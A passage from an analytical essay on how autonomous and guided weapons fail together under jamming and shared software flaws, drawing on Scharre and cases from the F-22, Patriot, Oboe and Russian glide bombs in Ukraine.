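| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 10% | 1% |

An average failure rate cannot distinguish these cases. An army that needs at least 40 drones to get through would do better with two versions, even though it would lose half its drones more often. Testers also learn little more about a shared flaw from flying 100 identical drones past the same jammer than from flying a few. An enemy who discovers what triggers the flaw can trigger it in every attack until someone repairs it, so the failure rate would rise above 10%.

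Several American F-22 fighters had the same failure in February 2007, on their first overseas deployment. Time reports that their software had no instructions for crossing the International Date Line. A retired general quoted by Defense Industry Daily said the jets lost their navigation, fuel systems and some communications, and that the pilots could not reset the systems. FlightGlobal says 12 aircraft turned back, while Scharre says eight had the fault. The Air Force's account, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), confirms a software problem affecting navigation but does not mention the date line.

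In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* says more than a dozen boats idled, and quotes Anduril's reply that such failures are a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. A low failure rate is a weaker defence if one rare fault can stop all the boats than if they break down one at a time.

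Remotely controlled weapons can fail together too. In August 2025, an outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen Navy drone boats drifting off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). After SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink on 1 February 2026, the Institute for the Study of War judged that Russia was already less able to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range. Every Excalibur shell also depended on GPS. Autonomy can remove a shared communications link but adds shared software, so it might make mass failures more or less likely.

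### Striking the wrong target

A jammed shell usually lands in a field, but an autonomous weapon that misidentifies what it detects may attack civilians or its own side. Scharre compares two weapons that home on radars, the American HARM missile and the Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes toward a known or likely radar, while the Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would be more likely to find a friendly radar. A drone carrying several missiles could repeat the mistake until it had fired them all.

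During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 24 March its software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft failed, and the operator approved the shot. On 2 April a battery's radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radio interference. The operator made the system ready without realising that it would then fire automatically, and a Patriot missile hit an American F/A-18. Scharre does not attribute either failure to an Iraqi countermeasure.

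These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,000 sorties. The 18% is a better measure of how far to trust a decision to fire, while the rate per sortie is a better measure of the danger to a pilot on an ordinary flight.

CNA, an American research organisation, was less worried. It argued in 2018 that common fears about autonomous weapons either do not match the technology or ignore the larger process through which armed forces use weapons. It judged the risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire from these causes to be low. Patriot provides evidence for and against this view. The process around it included an operator and separate identification equipment, and both failed. But people also put the batteries on standby after the first shootdown, and Scharre thinks a Patriot that nobody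 could stop might have shot down far more friendly aircraft. CNA's argument is therefore weaker for a weapon that is out of contact with its operators.

### What autonomy could improve

Autonomy's clearest advantage is removing the radio link that jammers attack. It can also help crews find targets. One user told Radio Svoboda that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away when the pilot may not see it at all.

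But the cameras and software that replace the link have their own weaknesses, as the Go experiments suggest. Without the link, the operator also cannot call off an attack. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, thinks full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026) concludes that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator.

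Engineers can also repair software quickly. Lockheed Martin had a patch for the F-22 within 48 hours. One patch can fix a flaw in every copy, whereas an air force has to retrain its pilots crew by crew. But the F-22 pilots came home and described what had happened. If an attack drone disappears beyond radio range, its makers may not know whether a jammer, the weather or their own code caused the loss. Some failures also need new hardware, which takes much longer.

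Several sensors could check one another. If three checks each miss 10% of errors independently, all three will miss only 0.1% of errors. The Tornado crew died because three checks failed together. An Army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question", so the operator's check was not independent of the software's. If an operator approves 90% of the errors that get past the other two checks, all three will miss 0.9% of errors. Similarly, a camera and an infrared sensor may both fail in thick cloud, when a radar would still work.

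Attackers using cheap drones can tolerate heavy losses. Ukraine intercepted 87% of attacking drones in February 2026, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. On the four nights when Russia launched about 400 drones, Ukraine intercepted at least 89% of them, so at most about 44 got through each night. Russia kept expanding its drone force anyway. According to President Zelensky, Russian documents include plans for more jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, at a cost of $12 billion (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

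As with salvos of missiles, launching more drones helps most if their failures are independent. Failures are roughly independent against interceptors, which have to stop drones one at a time, but not against a jammer or a software trick that stops them all. Large numbers therefore help least against these shared failures, which are Scharre's main worry.

### Crews as rescuers and as the weak step

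People worked around many of the older weapons' failures without changing the weapons. Topgun taught crews to fire within their missiles' limits, and German night-fighter pilots found bombers without radar. The F-22 pilots had no time to fix the fault, but they followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii.

An example from Scharre shows how a person can prevent a mistaken strike in a few seconds. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E was steering a bomb toward a reported radar in Serbia, using video from the bomb's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. A fully automatic bomb might have hit the church, even if it could steer more accurately than the crew. But the crew needed a working video link to intervene, and a jammer could have cut it.

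Crew errors were the main problem in other cases. By the Ault Report's figures, aircrew errors accounted for most of the drop in the Sparrow's performance from firings at home to combat. Different crews can also make the same mistakes. German submariners often mistook premature torpedo explosions for hits, and the Patriot crews habitually trusted their equipment. Scharre reasonably argues that variety among people protects against mass failure, but shared training and doctrine weaken that protection.

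Scharre's preferred solution is to automate the steps that machines do better and keep a person to approve the attack. The American C-RAM gun system works this way. It automatically tracks and aims at incoming rockets and mortar shells, and keeps a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft, but an operator checks each target before the gun fires. This suits a gun defending a base, where the operator is nearby, but an attack drone far behind enemy lines may have no contact with anyone who could approve its attack.

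A force can still adapt its drones after removing the pilot. Planners can change their routes, height and timing, and engineers can study which drones succeed. Both would need reports from the front, whereas a pilot under fire can see the problem and try something else at once.

### The selection problem and weapons that kept working

Historians write about these weapons because they failed, so the published cases can't be used to estimate how often weapons fail against countermeasures. Suppose 200 weapons meet serious countermeasures and 20 are defeated. If historians write about 18 of the defeated weapons and 18 of the 180 survivors, half the published cases will be failures, although the actual failure rate is 10%. Secrecy can bias the record the other way, since armed forces have reason to hide weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

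A fairer sample would include weapons whether or not they failed. The five Western GPS-guided weapons used in Ukraine come closest. Ukraine stopped using two of them, Excalibur and the ground-launched GLSDB, and kept using the other three. Two failures out of five gives a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 77% for the failure rate. Even that interval is too narrow, because all five weapons faced the same opponent and depended on the same satellites.

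Oboe, a British bombing aid, survived jamming. Two ground stations in England measured their distance from an aircraft in much the same way as the German Y-Gerät, which the British had jammed easily. Oboe began guiding bombers over Germany in December 1942, and the share of bombs that hit their targets roughly doubled. When the Germans first tried to jam it, in August 1943, the British had already moved to a much shorter wavelength. They kept transmitting the old signals as a ruse, and the Germans did not discover the change until July 1944. By then a version even more resistant to jamming was in service. Only a few fast, high-flying aircraft used Oboe at a time, which also made it hard to attack in other ways.

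Russia's glide bombs seem to have lost much of their accuracy to jamming and then recovered. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Glide Bombs Are No Longer Precise*, citing a Forbes report of 26 February 2025, says Ukrainian jamming was forcing Russia to use significantly more bombs for the same results. An expert quoted by Charter97 said Ukraine was exploiting a software error in the bombs' Kometa-M receiver. If so, the bombs shared a flaw of the kind Scharre describes.

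Russia had moved from four-element to eight-element antennas by March 2024. Twelve-element versions appeared in April 2025, and sixteen-element ones have since entered mass production. An antenna can usually block jamming from one fewer direction than it has elements, so going from four elements to sixteen raises the limit from three directions to fifteen. Russia also doubled the bombs' range to more than 95 km, which lets aircraft drop them from beyond most Ukrainian air defences, according to Trench Art's *Ukraine Learned How to Jam Russian Bombs*.

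Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) describes how the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua used satellite images to measure the recovery. In one area in June 2025, 285 of 704 bomb craters were outside fields, 1.3 times the number expected if the bombs had fallen at random (about 218). In another area, from May to July 2026, the ratio was between nearly 2 and 3.5. It fell slightly over those months, perhaps because Ukraine was adapting its jamming.

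The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The researchers did not know where the Russians had aimed, and the ratio depends on the terrain. The ratio could not have exceeded 3.2 in the 2025 area even if every bomb had landed outside the fields, so the 2026 area must have had a larger share of fields. According to the analyst Clement Molin, quoted in bne IntelliNews's *Russia's glide bombs are wildly inaccurate*, about half of the bombs still land in open terrain. They remain useful partly because a single bomb can flatten a building.

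Oboe and the glide bombs kept working largely because their owners kept replacing the part the enemy attacked. The aircraft-dropped GBU-39 probably benefited from an accurate position at release. Autonomous weapons could have similar advantages if their makers can swap sensors quickly and include a second way to navigate. But neither these three successes nor the dozen failures are a random sample, and Excalibur failed in Ukraine despite its planned new receiver.

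### Misplaced confidence and escalation

Scharre's main worry about escalation is an armed autonomous drone patrolling during a crisis. Commanders might send one because it can react quickly and keep operating if an enemy jams its communications. It could then attack a real enemy target when its commander wanted to avoid a fight. A high score on a test range might encourage commanders to take that risk, particularly if the tests covered only wartime targets and nobody had checked how the drone responds to jamming or deception.

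Scharre's examples come from fields other than autonomous weapons. In May 2010, automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones share index down by almost 10% within minutes, although researchers dispute the exact causes. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading after sudden falls, but there is no comparable authority that can stop the fighting in a war.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought an attack with only five made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, since the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

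These cases make the danger of escalation plausible but don't show how likely it is. No good evidence shows that any of the weapon failures from Knickebein to Excalibur started or widened a war. Most happened in wars already under way, where misplaced confidence led to lost aircraft and wasted ammunition and time. Israel's overconfidence about Egypt's missiles before 1973, for example, led to heavy losses but not a wider war. The risk of escalation would be greatest before fighting starts, so it depends heavily on whether governments let armed autonomous weapons patrol in peacetime.
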